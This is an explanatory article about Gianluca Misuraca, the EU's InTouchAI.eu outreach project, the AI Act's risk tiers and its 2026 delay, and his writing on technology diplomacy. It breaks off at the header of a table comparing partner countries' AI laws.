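# Gianluca Misuraca, InTouchAI.eu and the international promotion of EU AI governance

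## Gianluca Misuraca and the EU's approach to AI

Gianluca Misuraca is a researcher and consultant on digital government, the field that studies how public administrations use technology. From September 2020 to December 2023 he led InTouchAI.eu, a project through which the European Commission, the EU's executive, promoted its approach to artificial intelligence outside the EU. That approach centres on the AI Act, a regulation that the Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. The duties it imposes depend on how risky a use of AI is. Misuraca has also written about diplomacy over technology, global rules for AI, and governments that both regulate AI and use it.

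### Career

Misuraca came to the project from the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre. He was a senior scientist there from 2009 to 2020 and led research on digital governance, social innovation and AI, according to *Gianluca Misuraca*, a 2026 profile from ICEGOV, a conference on electronic governance. The exact dates come from Partito Socialista's *Curriculum Vitae Gianluca Carlo Misuraca*, which he signed in May 2024. For about five months in 2014, he worked instead as an independent consultant. Before 2009, he worked for the United Nations' Department of Economic and Social Affairs and directed a master's programme in digital governance at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne.

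Misuraca left the Joint Research Centre on 31 August 2020 and started at InTouchAI.eu the next day. The Commission's Service for Foreign Policy Instruments (FPI), which pays for EU foreign policy projects, funded the new project. The Commission had therefore employed Misuraca for most of eleven years before paying for the work he led. He knows EU policy far better than most people who write about it, but he is not independent enough to be an outside judge of its merits.

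In January 2021 he set up Inspiring Futures, a consultancy network with offices in Lausanne and Seville. He is its vice president for technology diplomacy. Most profiles call him its founder, but the World Governments Summit's *Gianluca Misuraca* calls him a co-founder. From June 2023 he also led Digital Partnerships in Action, another FPI project, which helps carry out the EU's digital agreements with Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

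His academic posts have changed recently, so older biographies are out of date. He founded and used to direct AI4GOV, a master's programme on AI in public services that the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid and the Politecnico di Milano run together. According to his ICEGOV profile, he has been scientific director of its successor initiative, AI4Gov-X, since January 2025. AI4Gov-X has a budget of €20 million and is partly funded by the EU. The same profile gives his affiliation as the design department of the Politecnico di Milano. The OECD's *Gianluca Misuraca* lists him as a member of its Expert Group on AI Futures and its wider network of AI experts.

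### From a strategy to a law

The policy Misuraca later promoted began with a strategy paper the European Commission published on 25 April 2018. TU Delft's *EU Communication on AI* summarises its three aims: to raise investment in AI and its use across the economy, to prepare workers and welfare systems for the changes AI would bring, and to provide an ethical and legal framework in line with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The policy combined industrial ambition with the protection of rights from the start. The European Commission's *Factsheet* (2018) promised in a single sentence that the approach would make the EU more competitive and "ensure trust based on European values".

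To work out the ethical part, the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI. It also opened an online forum, the European AI Alliance, where companies, researchers, civil society groups and members of the public could comment on the group's work. In April 2019 the experts published their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Trustworthy AI, in their definition, is lawful, ethical and robust, and they turned that into seven requirements:

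1. **Human agency and oversight.** People can make informed decisions about the system, and someone can step in or overrule it.
2. **Technical robustness and safety.** The system copes with errors and attacks, and has a fallback when something goes wrong.
3. **Privacy and data governance.** Its makers and users protect personal data and control the quality of the data and who has access to it.
4. **Transparency.** Others can trace and explain its decisions, and people know when they are dealing with a machine.
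5. **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.** It avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with different abilities.
6. **Societal and environmental well-being.** Its makers take account of its effects on society, democracy and the environment.
7. **Accountability.** Auditors can examine it, someone answers for its results, and people whom it harms can seek redress.

These seven requirements were voluntary, though companies still had to follow existing laws, for instance on data protection. The group later added a checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, for developers to test their own systems. EU documents also use the term "human-centric" AI, meaning AI that serves people and respects fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law. The term is broad enough that InTouchAI.eu later worked on defining it.

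In February 2020 the Commission then published a White Paper, its usual format for presenting a policy idea before it drafts a law. The paper drew heavily on the expert group's work. It proposed an "ecosystem of excellence", meaning research, skills and investment, and an "ecosystem of trust", meaning rules. A public consultation brought in more than 1,215 contributions, about 400 of them position papers, according to the European Commission's *The European AI Alliance*. The Commission kept both parts in its April 2021 package, which contained the draft AI Act and a revised Coordinated Plan on AI. The plan aligns the investments and policies of the Commission and the member states.

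The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then negotiated the draft for more than two years. Their largest addition was a chapter on general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August.

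InTouchAI.eu started seven months after the White Paper and seven months before the draft law, and it finished seven months before the final text came into force. Throughout the project, Misuraca's team was explaining to other countries a law that the EU had not yet passed and, at first, had not yet drafted.

### How the AI Act works

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk, which the Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, from the German regulator, defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. There are four levels:

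- **Unacceptable risk.** The EU bans these uses outright. One example is social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour or character and treats them worse for it in unrelated settings. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices in all.
- **High risk.** These uses are legal but carry heavy duties. Software that sorts job applications belongs here.
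- **Limited risk.** The duty is mainly to be open about the AI. A company that runs a chatbot has to make sure that users know they are talking to a machine.
- **Minimal risk.** The Act adds no duties of its own for most of these systems, such as email spam filters.

The Act classifies a system by its purpose rather than its technique. The same text classifier is minimal-risk when it filters spam and high-risk when it ranks job applicants. A system can become high-risk by two routes, which now have different deadlines. It may serve one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement and migration. Or it may be part of a product that already needs safety approval under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device.

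Most of the Act's substance concerns high-risk systems. Before selling such a system, its provider (the company that develops it or puts it on the market) must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* lists risk management, data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and robustness. Much of the 2019 list has therefore become binding law for these systems, though environmental well-being has not. An organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls a deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance and assign a competent person to oversee it. Public bodies have some further duties.

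General-purpose models have separate rules because nobody can predict everything people will use them for. Their providers must document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. If training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic" risk, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. The provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

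The Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also applies to providers and deployers abroad if people use the system's output in the EU, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. A firm in Seoul that ranks job applicants for an employer in Madrid has to comply, even if its software runs only on a server in Korea. The Act exempts systems built solely for military, defence or national security purposes, as well as research before a product's release.

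### What applies today

The Act takes effect in stages, and in 2026 the EU changed the dates of the most important ones. The current dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
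| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but some older systems had until 2 December 2026 |
| Ninth ban, on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | None (added in 2026) | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In early December 2026, all nine bans, the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models apply. Regulators have been able to enforce them since August, except for the newest ban, which took effect on 2 December. The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They have been delayed by sixteen months for job-application software and by a year for AI in products such as lifts and toys (examples from Euronews, 2026).

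The delay is partly due to late technical standards. The Act states its requirements for high-risk AI systems in general terms and leaves the technical detail to European standards. A company that follows those standards is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, it has to work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" data or adequate oversight means. The Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, and the rest are still in development, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Several member states were also slow to name the authorities that would enforce the Act.

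The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament voted for the package on 16 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before the first high-risk rules would have started to apply.

Critics attacked the amendments from opposite sides. European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of civil liberties groups, wanted Parliament to reject them. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi complained that the EU advertises itself abroad as a pioneer of trustworthy AI while weakening its own law before that law has started to work, and called the EU "a champion in a race to the bottom". Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments hardly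 changed this, so the EU has only postponed the problem. The two disagree about how much the substance changed, but not about the delay. The delay matters for anyone promoting the EU model to other governments, because a ministry that wants to know whether the high-risk rules protect people, or what they cost, will have no European experience to study until around 2028.

### Why the EU wanted partners abroad

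The Commission had several reasons to promote the AI Act abroad even though the law already reaches foreign companies, and the one it states most openly is shared standards. While the Act was still a proposal, the Commission undertook in *AI Excellence* to "encourage the adoption of global rules and standards on AI" and to work more closely with like-minded countries. It later said more bluntly that it wants to lead global efforts on AI and make sure that international agreements "align with our approach". Shared standards matter in practice because so much of the Act depends on technical standards. If the rest of the world settled on different ones, companies would have to build and document their systems twice, and European rules would look unusual.

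Market access is a related motive, though it is easier to infer from how the Act works than from those stated aims. A South Korean company that sells recruitment software in Europe must meet EU requirements regardless of Korean law. If Korea adopts similar rules, the company can build one product for both markets. A European company selling in Korea would also benefit, because it has already done most of the compliance work. Without similar rules elsewhere, European firms bear compliance costs at home that their competitors avoid outside Europe.

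The EU also has an interest in gaining influence over AI. The companies that build the most capable models are mostly American and Chinese, so the EU cannot shape the technology through its own industry to the same degree. But it has a large single market and long experience writing rules for it, and if other governments adopt those rules, the EU gains a say that its companies would not have given it. The Commission promotes the Act as a law that "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". It also discusses AI with partners including the United States, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and in the G7, the G20, the OECD and the United Nations.

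The Act covers AI systems on the EU market and output used in the EU. EU law does not apply when a Brazilian ministry uses a Brazilian system to decide on benefits for people in Brazil. Rules for such cases have to come from the country's own government, which the EU can only try to persuade.

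## How InTouchAI.eu promoted EU AI policy abroad

The Commission hired outside help for some of that persuasion through a service contract called InTouchAI.eu, short for International Outreach for human-centric Artificial Intelligence. The FPI paid a group of consultancies for experts, research and help with events, while Commission officials still conducted the talks with other governments.

### The contract and the team

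The contract, number PI/2020/418-042, was worth €2,497,100, according to GFA Consulting Group's *International alliance for a human-centric approach to Artificial Intelligence*. GFA, a German consultancy, shared the work with other firms. They included the Czech and Polish branches of the accounting and consulting firm PwC, according to PwC's *Support for International outreach for human-centric artificial intelligence initiative*. Spread over the 40 months that Misuraca led the project, the contract comes to about €750,000 a year, enough for a small team, its travel and a few conferences. AI4Gov-X, the programme Misuraca now directs, has eight times the budget.

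Sources differ on when the project ended. Misuraca's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) gives 31 December 2023 as his last day as team leader, while GFA dates the contract 2020–2024. Both may be right, since a contract can stay open for final reports after the team has stopped work, but neither source explains the difference.

Gry Hasselbalch, who writes on data ethics, led the research. GFA Consulting Group lists three objectives for the team:

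1. Help the EU develop "responsible leadership" in global discussions on AI.
2. Create the conditions for policies, practices and standards that give AI an ethical and legal framework.
3. Make the public more aware of the challenges and opportunities of AI.

Beyond these, the Commission hoped to prepare for a global alliance on AI. GFA gives no target for any of the objectives, such as a number of countries or new laws, so it is hard to tell what would have counted as success. The second objective matters most because it concerns what other governments do. It is cautiously worded, since the team could "create the conditions" for new policies without any government adopting one.

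The project's work with individual countries began with Japan, Canada and Australia, and GFA mentions South Korea as a later possibility. In November 2022 Misuraca named the United States, India and Japan as examples of the talks his team supported, and PwC later cited better relations with India, Singapore and Mexico. These changes probably followed the Commission's diplomatic calendar. For instance, the EU and the United States set up their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating policy, in 2021, after the contract had started.

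### Support for official talks

According to the European Commission's *European Human-Centric Approaches to AI & Collaborations Shown at PPF & COP27*, Misuraca told the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation, that the team supported Commission officials in their policy dialogues. It gathered examples of AI practice from the EU and elsewhere so that both sides of a discussion would understand what the EU meant by human-centric AI. Officials could also use these examples at the OECD and at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture.

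Most work of this kind leaves no public record. For example, outsiders cannot read an expert's briefing for a closed meeting or find out whether it changed anyone's mind. The main exception is a list of AI terms that the EU and the United States drew up together.

The EU and the US agreed on a joint roadmap for AI in late 2022. Csernatoni (2023) welcomed its ambitions but argued that the first step should be to define popular terms such as "trustworthy" and "human-centric". A working group of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council took on this task and published 65 definitions on 31 May 2023 (date from Digital Policy Alert's *Issued US-EU Trade and Technology Council joint statement*).

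The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* describes how the experts collected existing definitions from each side, compared them, and then chose one or wrote their own. For "human-centric AI", they had a passage from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines but no American definition. They wrote a new definition, citing the guidelines and Hasselbalch's 2021 book *Data Ethics of Power*. It describes an approach that "prioritises human ethical responsibility, dynamic qualities, understanding and meaning", gives people "meaningful agency", and serves human and environmental well-being with respect for human rights and the rule of law.

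Misuraca (2023), in *AI in the public sector*, his slides for a workshop that September, quoted this definition and wrote that InTouchAI.eu had supported the EU in developing it. The list supports this, since one of the two works behind the definition is by the project's research lead. When the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council published a second edition of the list in April 2024, it named Hasselbalch as one of the group's six experts, with InTouchAI.eu as her affiliation. The other five were three staff of the US standards agency NIST, a Commission official, and Andrea Renda of CEPS, a Brussels think tank. Krisstina Rao, also from InTouchAI.eu, was among the supporting staff. The contribution to the list is the project's best-documented result, and the evidence comes from a document that American officials helped to write.

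The resulting list is modest, though, and not binding. The experts wrote that they were not aiming for complete harmonisation, and they left out any term that lawmakers on either side were still defining.

The wording also lasted less than a year. The group asked for outside comments in autumn 2023, received 34 contributions and amended 24 of the original definitions, including this one. The new text drops the phrase about responsibility, dynamic qualities, understanding and meaning. It gives priority to "enhancing human capabilities rather than replacing them" and keeps the references to meaningful agency, human rights and the rule of law. This is an improvement because an official can ask whether a system will replace caseworkers or help them, but it is hard to know how anyone would check a system for "dynamic qualities".

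### What "human-centric" means

Others have complained that the term is vague. MyData (2025), which campaigns for people's control over data about them, writes that EU data policy has "rarely operationally defined" the word human-centric and that careless use has taken away much of its meaning. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The EU needs a clear pitch for its human-centric approach* adds that European policymakers struggle to explain to other countries how their approach differs from the "people-centred" development that China promotes. InTouchAI.eu needed to answer both complaints because it existed to promote human-centric AI.

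Its most direct answer was a study by Carolina Aguerre and Hasselbalch, published as DataEthics.eu's *The EU Human-Centric Approach to AI* (2024). The two authors agree with the critics about the starting point. Many AI frameworks around the world now name the human-centric approach as their foundation, they write, but nobody had properly defined it. In their summary they give the term four connected meanings:

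- **In law**, it means the AI Act's method of weighing the benefits of AI against its risks to individuals and society.
- **In ethics**, it means the seven requirements for trustworthy AI and the values in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also means attention to problems typical of AI, such as systems whose workings nobody can see.
- **In direction**, it means that AI should benefit humanity as a whole rather than a few people, and that human welfare comes before a system's economic success.
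- **In history**, it means the EU's response since the 1990s to the ethical problems of digital technology and big data.

Aguerre and Hasselbalch tie the term to the Charter and the rule of law, and so to civil and political rights that people hold against their own government. This helps with the comparison to China, because a government can pursue "people-centred" economic development without granting those rights.

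Aguerre and Hasselbalch have made the term "human-centric" easier to explain, but a developer would still need other documents to apply it. Suppose a ministry outside the EU wants to buy software that flags suspicious benefit claims, and asks whether the product is human-centric. Under the first two meanings, it would consult the AI Act's requirements and the expert group's checklist. Both are useful, but the ministry could have used them without the term. The third meaning adds something because it ranks welfare above profit, but the summary doesn't explain how to apply that ranking when, for example, a more careful system costs twice as much. The ranking also fits awkwardly with EU policy, which since 2018 has presented competitiveness and trust as goals that support each other.

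DataEthics.eu, a Danish think tank, did not put the study online until 10 October 2024, nine months after Misuraca's team had finished it. Commission officials may have used the earlier version written for the project, but audiences at the project's events could not have read the published one. The FPI funded the original research and Misuraca contributed to the study, so it is an insider's account of EU policy. According to its disclaimer, the views are the experts' own and the Commission does not vouch for the accuracy of the data.

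### Events and audiences

The third kind of work was the most visible. The team organised events, or took part in them, in five countries:

| Date | Event | The project's part |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 September 2021 | High-level conference on AI, Slovenia | Official launch of the project |
| 15–16 March 2022 | Expo Dubai | Forum on trustworthy AI, workshops on health and sustainability |
| 11–12 November 2022 | Paris Peace Forum | Stand and speakers at two roundtables |
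| 14–15 November 2022 | COP27, the UN climate conference in Egypt | Two sessions on AI and sustainability |
| 16–17 November 2023 | European AI Alliance Assembly, Madrid | Preparation of panels, interviews and the final report |

Misuraca's team launched the project at a conference in Slovenia, a year into the contract. One likely reason for the delay is that the team had little to present before the draft AI Act came out in April 2021. The conference was the first official event on the draft and its accompanying plans, according to GOV.SI's *Slovenia and EU on the path to the safe use of AI* (2021). In the European Commission's *Welcome to the future of AI!*, the organisers called it the first in a series. They wanted to take the discussion beyond Europe through "structured dialogues" with like-minded countries and international organisations.

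The next events were in Dubai. In the European Commission's *From Slovenia to EXPO Dubai*, Misuraca outlined a forum at the Italian pavilion on the EU's efforts to promote trustworthy AI, followed by two workshops at the Spanish pavilion. He was to moderate the workshop on health and Hasselbalch the one on sustainability. The sustainability workshop produced recommendations that the team took to COP27 eight months later.

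Part of the team's role at the Paris Peace Forum was to give Commission officials an audience. Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI, presented the draft AI Act at a roundtable and explained that companies would mostly assess their own systems. Hasselbalch, who spoke at the same roundtable, was more critical. She argued that a law such as the AI Act sets a threshold for how much risk a society will tolerate, so it matters whose interests determine which risks count. She also wanted a "planet-centric" approach that includes environmental harm.

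The COP27 panel at the Danish pavilion, which Misuraca moderated, shows a weakness in this kind of outreach. One of its topics was how people outside Europe see the EU's approach to AI and how much influence that approach has there, but all five speakers were European experts.

The European Commission page on the two November events opens with the claim that they brought the EU's approach to "thousands" of people, on site or online. Its own figures are small:

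- The Paris roundtable on AI risk had about 1,300 online views.
- The Paris session on AI and international development, where Misuraca spoke, had 836.
- One of the COP27 sessions had 90, plus an unknown number of people in the room.
- For the Danish pavilion panel there is only a note of "50+" people on site. The drafters left question marks after both COP27 entries.

The online views add up to about 2,200, so "thousands" is just about defensible if every view was a different person or if many people stopped at the stand in Paris. These numbers are relevant only to the third objective, public awareness, and they are low for that. It is not clear from them whether anyone who shapes AI policy in another country was watching. None of the five events took place in Japan, Canada or Australia, where the project had planned to start.

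The law was also still changing when the team presented it abroad. The version shown in Dubai, for example, did not yet have its chapter on general-purpose models. An advantage of presenting it early was that foreign governments could comment while the EU could still change the text. But the team did not always present the law as a draft. Misuraca's slides from September 2023 include the line that the AI Act is "already a blueprint for the whole world".

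### The Madrid declaration

The last large event had the most tangible political result. In November 2023, twelve countries signed a declaration on AI in Madrid at the fourth assembly of the European AI Alliance, the Commission's forum for discussing AI policy. The signatories were Belgium, Estonia, Germany, Slovenia, Spain and seven countries from Latin America and the Caribbean: Argentina, Chile, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Mexico, Panama and Uruguay.

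According to La Moncloa's *Spain promotes cooperation and regulatory convergence on AI* (2023), the Spanish government's summary, they promised to exchange good practices and regulatory measures, and to hold regular talks aimed at making their AI rules more alike. They also promised to encourage AI in Spanish, Portuguese and other EU languages, and to set up controlled environments where small companies can test new systems. The summary contains no promise by the Latin American governments to adopt anything like the AI Act.

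PwC lists the declaration among the benefits of InTouchAI.eu, together with a "clear political alliance" with Latin American countries. The Spanish government credits its own presidency of the Council of the EU, a role that member states hold in turn for six months, and does not mention the project. The details favour Spain:

- **The negotiation.** The countries reached agreement in a closed session chaired by Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI. The Commission and UNESCO also took part.
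- **PwC's tasks.** PwC's staff helped to plan the expert panels, briefed the speakers, arranged recorded interviews from India and Singapore, and drafted the final report. PwC does not claim to have drafted or negotiated the declaration.
- **The organisers.** The European Commission's *4th European AI Alliance Assembly* (2023) names only the Spanish digital ministry and the Commission.
- **Earlier work.** Slovenia and Spain already chaired a working group on AI with the region, and had held a high-level dialogue on digitalisation in December 2022, according to GOV.SI's *4th European AI Alliance Assembly on EU-LAC cooperation*. They had also drafted a plan for cooperation on AI, which was due for discussion in Colombia ten days after the assembly.

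InTouchAI.eu helped run the assembly, and a well-run conference makes it easier for ministers to meet, but the declaration would very probably have happened without the project. PwC also overstates the declaration's scope by calling it an agreement between "the EU and Latin American Countries". According to the Spanish government's list, only five of the EU's 27 member states signed, and the EU itself did not.

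No independent evaluation of InTouchAI.eu appears to be public. Nearly everything known about its work comes from the Commission, which funded it, from the project team, and from consultancies that use such projects to promote themselves for new contracts. Their accounts are good evidence that the events took place and the experts did the work. To learn whether any of it influenced policy, one would have to ask officials in the partner countries what they read, whom they met and what they did differently afterwards, and nobody seems to have published such a study.

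### The successor project

The FPI continued to pay for this kind of work through Digital Partnerships in Action. The Polish consultancy EPRD, one of the contractors, announced the project in July 2023 in its *Digital Partnerships in Action* (2023). The EU concluded the digital agreements behind the project with Japan in May 2022, South Korea in November 2022 and Singapore in February 2023, according to *Digital governance and partnerships* from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. Misuraca ran both projects at the same time for the last seven months of InTouchAI.eu.

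The new project helps to carry out existing agreements, whereas InTouchAI.eu promoted an approach to AI to governments that had not committed to it. AI is only one of the subjects these agreements cover. EPRD's *About the project* gives the aim as "alignment and convergence" across the digital economy, to make digital trade and business links easier and to support a human-centric digital transformation. The objectives of InTouchAI.eu did not mention trade.

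Some of the countries that InTouchAI.eu singled out at the start now have such agreements. Besides Japan and South Korea, the European Commission's *Digital Partnerships* lists Canada as a fourth partner, though the successor project does not cover it. Australia is not on the list. These agreements are weak evidence of the earlier project's influence, because the Commission chose those countries in 2020 as governments that already shared its views, which made them likely partners from the start.

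*Shared Gains, Secure Links* (Ergenc, Senczyszyn and colleagues, 2026) is an outside assessment of the partnerships, based on interviews with officials and other participants in Brussels and several Asian capitals. Its authors work at CEPS, whose staff had sat with Hasselbalch in the EU-US working group, but the paper is critical of the EU. It concludes that the goals of the partnerships "remain underachieved", mainly because so many EU departments, member states and foreign ministries pursue their own aims and nobody coordinates them. It rates South Korea's partnership as the most complete in Asia. That partnership comes with a trade agreement on digital services and access to the EU's research programme.

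Ergenc and colleagues also question whether shared values lead to shared policy, since like-minded governments can have different interests. Singapore, for instance, treats its European partnerships as a way to gain market access and regulatory advantages, not as a commitment to common values. Ergenc and colleagues advise the EU to build on joint research, which divides the partners less than trade and investment do.

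## Technology diplomacy and the case for global AI rules

Misuraca was leading InTouchAI.eu when he and Pierre Rossel, the president of Inspiring Futures, wrote a theory of how governments with different interests can negotiate. They wrote it for a conference in Rome in November 2022 and call it technology diplomacy, meaning the skill of negotiating over technology as something at stake, rather than only using it as a tool of diplomacy.

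### The argument

Misuraca and Rossel's *The art of Technology Diplomacy* (2022) begins by claiming that no technology is democratic by nature. They recall that Thierry Gaudin, a French forecaster, expected the Minitel (France's forerunner of the web) and then the internet to make society more equal, because a network has no centre that broadcasts to everyone else. They answer that QAnon, the American conspiracy movement, could not have had the same success without social media. Most technologies develop in several directions. An app that tracks the spread of COVID-19, for example, helps doctors but also gets people used to surveillance.

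If a technology's effects depend on who controls it and how, then control is worth negotiating over. Misuraca and Rossel give computer chips and rare earths as examples. Europe buys both from a handful of countries, so it has to bargain even with governments whose conduct it rejects. Translation software used in those talks is a tool for the negotiation rather than its subject.

Negotiators therefore need to understand the technology well enough to know what they are giving away, and they need the social skills to work within and between organisations. Misuraca and Rossel want companies, cities and civil society groups to have these skills too. They also list six harms that negotiators should keep in mind whatever the official subject: new social divides, environmental damage, surveillance, disinformation and discrimination, the sale of personal data, and addiction.

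Vaccines show how the argument works. During the pandemic, rich countries could vaccinate their own people and still be unsafe, because a dangerous variant might emerge wherever many people had no protection. Sharing vaccines was therefore in their own interest, and governments discussed releasing the patents. But a country with the legal right to copy a vaccine still needs factories, staff and a health service to deliver the doses. Before the next variant emerges, someone has to bring together the companies with the know-how, the governments that would pay and the countries that need the vaccine.

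The example makes a good case that such deals take more than lawyers and diplomats, but a less convincing one for technology diplomacy. Misuraca and Rossel call the transfer a "tough Technology Diplomacy challenge" without explaining what a skilled negotiator would have offered the companies or why earlier talks lost momentum.

### The six postulates

Misuraca and Rossel then set out six principles for using technology diplomacy to support democracy:

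1. **It is not only for diplomats.** Local groups and social innovators matter as much as officials, and policies tend to fail if the two never meet.
2. **Authoritarian countries are not lost causes.** Their governments still have to negotiate, some of their people hold democratic values, and a third country can often mediate. Technology may be a subject on which talks remain possible.
3. **Developing countries need more than words.** Democracies have not always lived up to their values, and some resentment is understandable. Joint projects and education programmes do more than speeches.
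4. **The subject has no fixed limits.** It can include forests, biodiversity or the Great Barrier Reef, where technology plays only a supporting part.
5. **Local skills matter as well as global ones.** Communities have to master technology for their own purposes and can learn from similar places abroad.
6. **Intentions count.** Good intentions don't guarantee a democratic result, but it would be dangerous to rely on getting one by accident.

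The third principle is the most useful because it would have a project like InTouchAI.eu build things with partners instead of presenting an approach to them. Garcia (2025), a Brazilian diplomat, makes a similar point from the perspective of developing countries in *Technology for Whom and for What*. He asks what they want from technology talks that the great powers' struggle for supremacy seems to dominate. The fourth principle creates a problem because if replanting a forest can count as technology diplomacy, almost any international issue can.

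### Track One, Track Two and Track 1.5

The paper uses a distinction from peace negotiations. Track One diplomacy is official talks between governments. Track Two is unofficial contact between people outside government, such as academics or citizens' groups. Track 1.5 brings officials together with experts, companies and civil society. Misuraca and Rossel think Track 1.5 suits digital subjects, where governments are often not the only ones who decide. For example, technical communities have long helped to run the internet. They also think mixed groups can consider long-term options more easily than governments alone.

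According to the European Commission, Misuraca said when describing his project at the Paris Peace Forum that the field needs "multi-track diplomacy" because civil society, activists and the public all have a role. The group that wrote the EU-US list of AI terms is a good example of Track 1.5 diplomacy, since it mixed officials with outside experts.

It also shows a limit of the idea, because a partner government could reasonably treat experts paid by the Commission as part of the EU's side, even if they were free to disagree with its officials, as Hasselbalch did in Paris.

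### Other versions of the idea

An earlier version was narrower. In June 2021, diplomats, mediators and technologists met in Toledo to discuss AI in conflict resolution. Their *Toledo Declaration* (Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, 2021) suggested that mediators could use AI to find patterns in past ceasefires or to gauge what a population thinks of a peace plan. It also called AI "a political stake", which became the central idea of the 2022 paper, but it still described technology diplomacy as support for official diplomats. Misuraca and Rossel endorsed the text, as did an FPI official in a personal capacity.

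A related event in Rome on the day the conference opened led to Re-Imagine Europa's *The Rome Declaration on Media Ecology and Technology Diplomacy*, signed by Misuraca, Rossel, Hasselbalch and others. The declaration calls for a European Technology Diplomacy Agency, which would train people to negotiate on technology and would deal first with disinformation. This proposal is much more concrete than the six postulates, but it does not specify the agency's budget or legal powers.

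In *Studying Tech Diplomacy*, Bjola and Kornprobst (2025) define tech diplomacy as a practice that changes quickly with the technology and is "polylateral", meaning that it involves many kinds of participants and, at a minimum, states and technology companies. They date it to 2017, when Denmark launched its "TechPlomacy" initiative, and count more than two dozen countries that have since appointed tech diplomats. They argue that "innovation power", the ability to create, regulate and integrate new technology, distinguishes tech diplomacy from digital diplomacy, in which foreign ministries use online tools to communicate, and from science diplomacy, which relies on scientific expertise.

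In both accounts, technology is more than a communication tool and governments cannot handle it alone. The accounts differ most over companies. Bjola and Kornprobst consider technology companies more powerful than most states because of their expertise, so bargaining with them is central. Misuraca and Rossel acknowledge that a few private companies control important technologies, but none of their six principles covers how to negotiate with one. This is a serious gap for AI, because a few companies build the most capable models and know more about them than any regulator. Misuraca and Rossel are clearer, though, about what tech diplomacy is for. A government could be very good at tech diplomacy as Bjola and Kornprobst define it and use it to attract investment, with no thought for democracy.

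### The "only way forward"

Misuraca made three larger claims about how the world should govern AI. In Paris he said the EU's strategy "is not only the AI Act" and pointed to the Coordinated Plan, which all member states had signed. He was right, and this breadth makes the EU's offer more attractive to a country that wants investment and skills but not a European-style law.

In his slides of September 2023, Misuraca called European digital sovereignty and global AI governance "two sides of the same coin". Digital sovereignty means control over the data, infrastructure and technology on which a society depends. The two goals can support each other, because a government that relies entirely on foreign AI companies has little leverage to make them follow its rules. But they can also conflict, because other countries exercising their own sovereignty may choose rules the EU dislikes. Bria (2026),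 in *Digital Sovereignty and a New Multilateralism for the AI Era*, tries to reconcile the two goals by treating AI, data and computing power as global public goods, which Europe would develop with the Global South. Under this approach, Europe would gain control over these resources but would also have to share it.

Misuraca's boldest claim is that the EU approach is more than a third way between the United States and China, and "can be the only way forward" to ethical and human-centric AI. This is partly true by definition, because EU institutions made "human-centric" a label for their own approach. To show that the EU approach is the only route, he would have to compare the results of different national policies, and the slides contain no such comparison.

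The claim is also hard to reconcile with the 2022 paper, in which he and Rossel warned against promoting democratic principles as the will of "countries eager to teach others how to behave". They wanted a shared effort that ends in compromise, which they called the core function of diplomacy. A negotiator who believes there is only one way forward has little to compromise on. In his defence, Misuraca wrote "can be", and he was addressing a workshop for European mapping agencies, not a foreign government. But partner countries can also read the slides, and some already distrust the subject. One study in Bjola and Kornprobst's collection finds that China criticises tech diplomacy as a tool of Western dominance while developing its own version.

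One passage in the slides repeats, in almost the same words and without naming a source, what Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had said two weeks earlier. It ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, calls for a global framework built on three pillars, and describes the AI Act as a blueprint for the whole world. Von der Leyen (2023), in *2023 State of the Union Address*, took the sentence on extinction from a statement by AI developers and academics, but the "blueprint" line is her own. The slides leave out her proposal for an expert panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, the UN's climate science body. The passage shows which official message Misuraca chose to repeat, but it is not evidence of his own view of extinction risk.

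### What partner countries did

If the EU approach were the only way forward, one would expect partner countries to have moved towards it. The table shows each government's position at the date given, for six that discuss AI with the EU and for Chile, which signed the Madrid declaration.

| Country | Law or policy | Close to the AI Act | Different from it |
|---|---|---|---|
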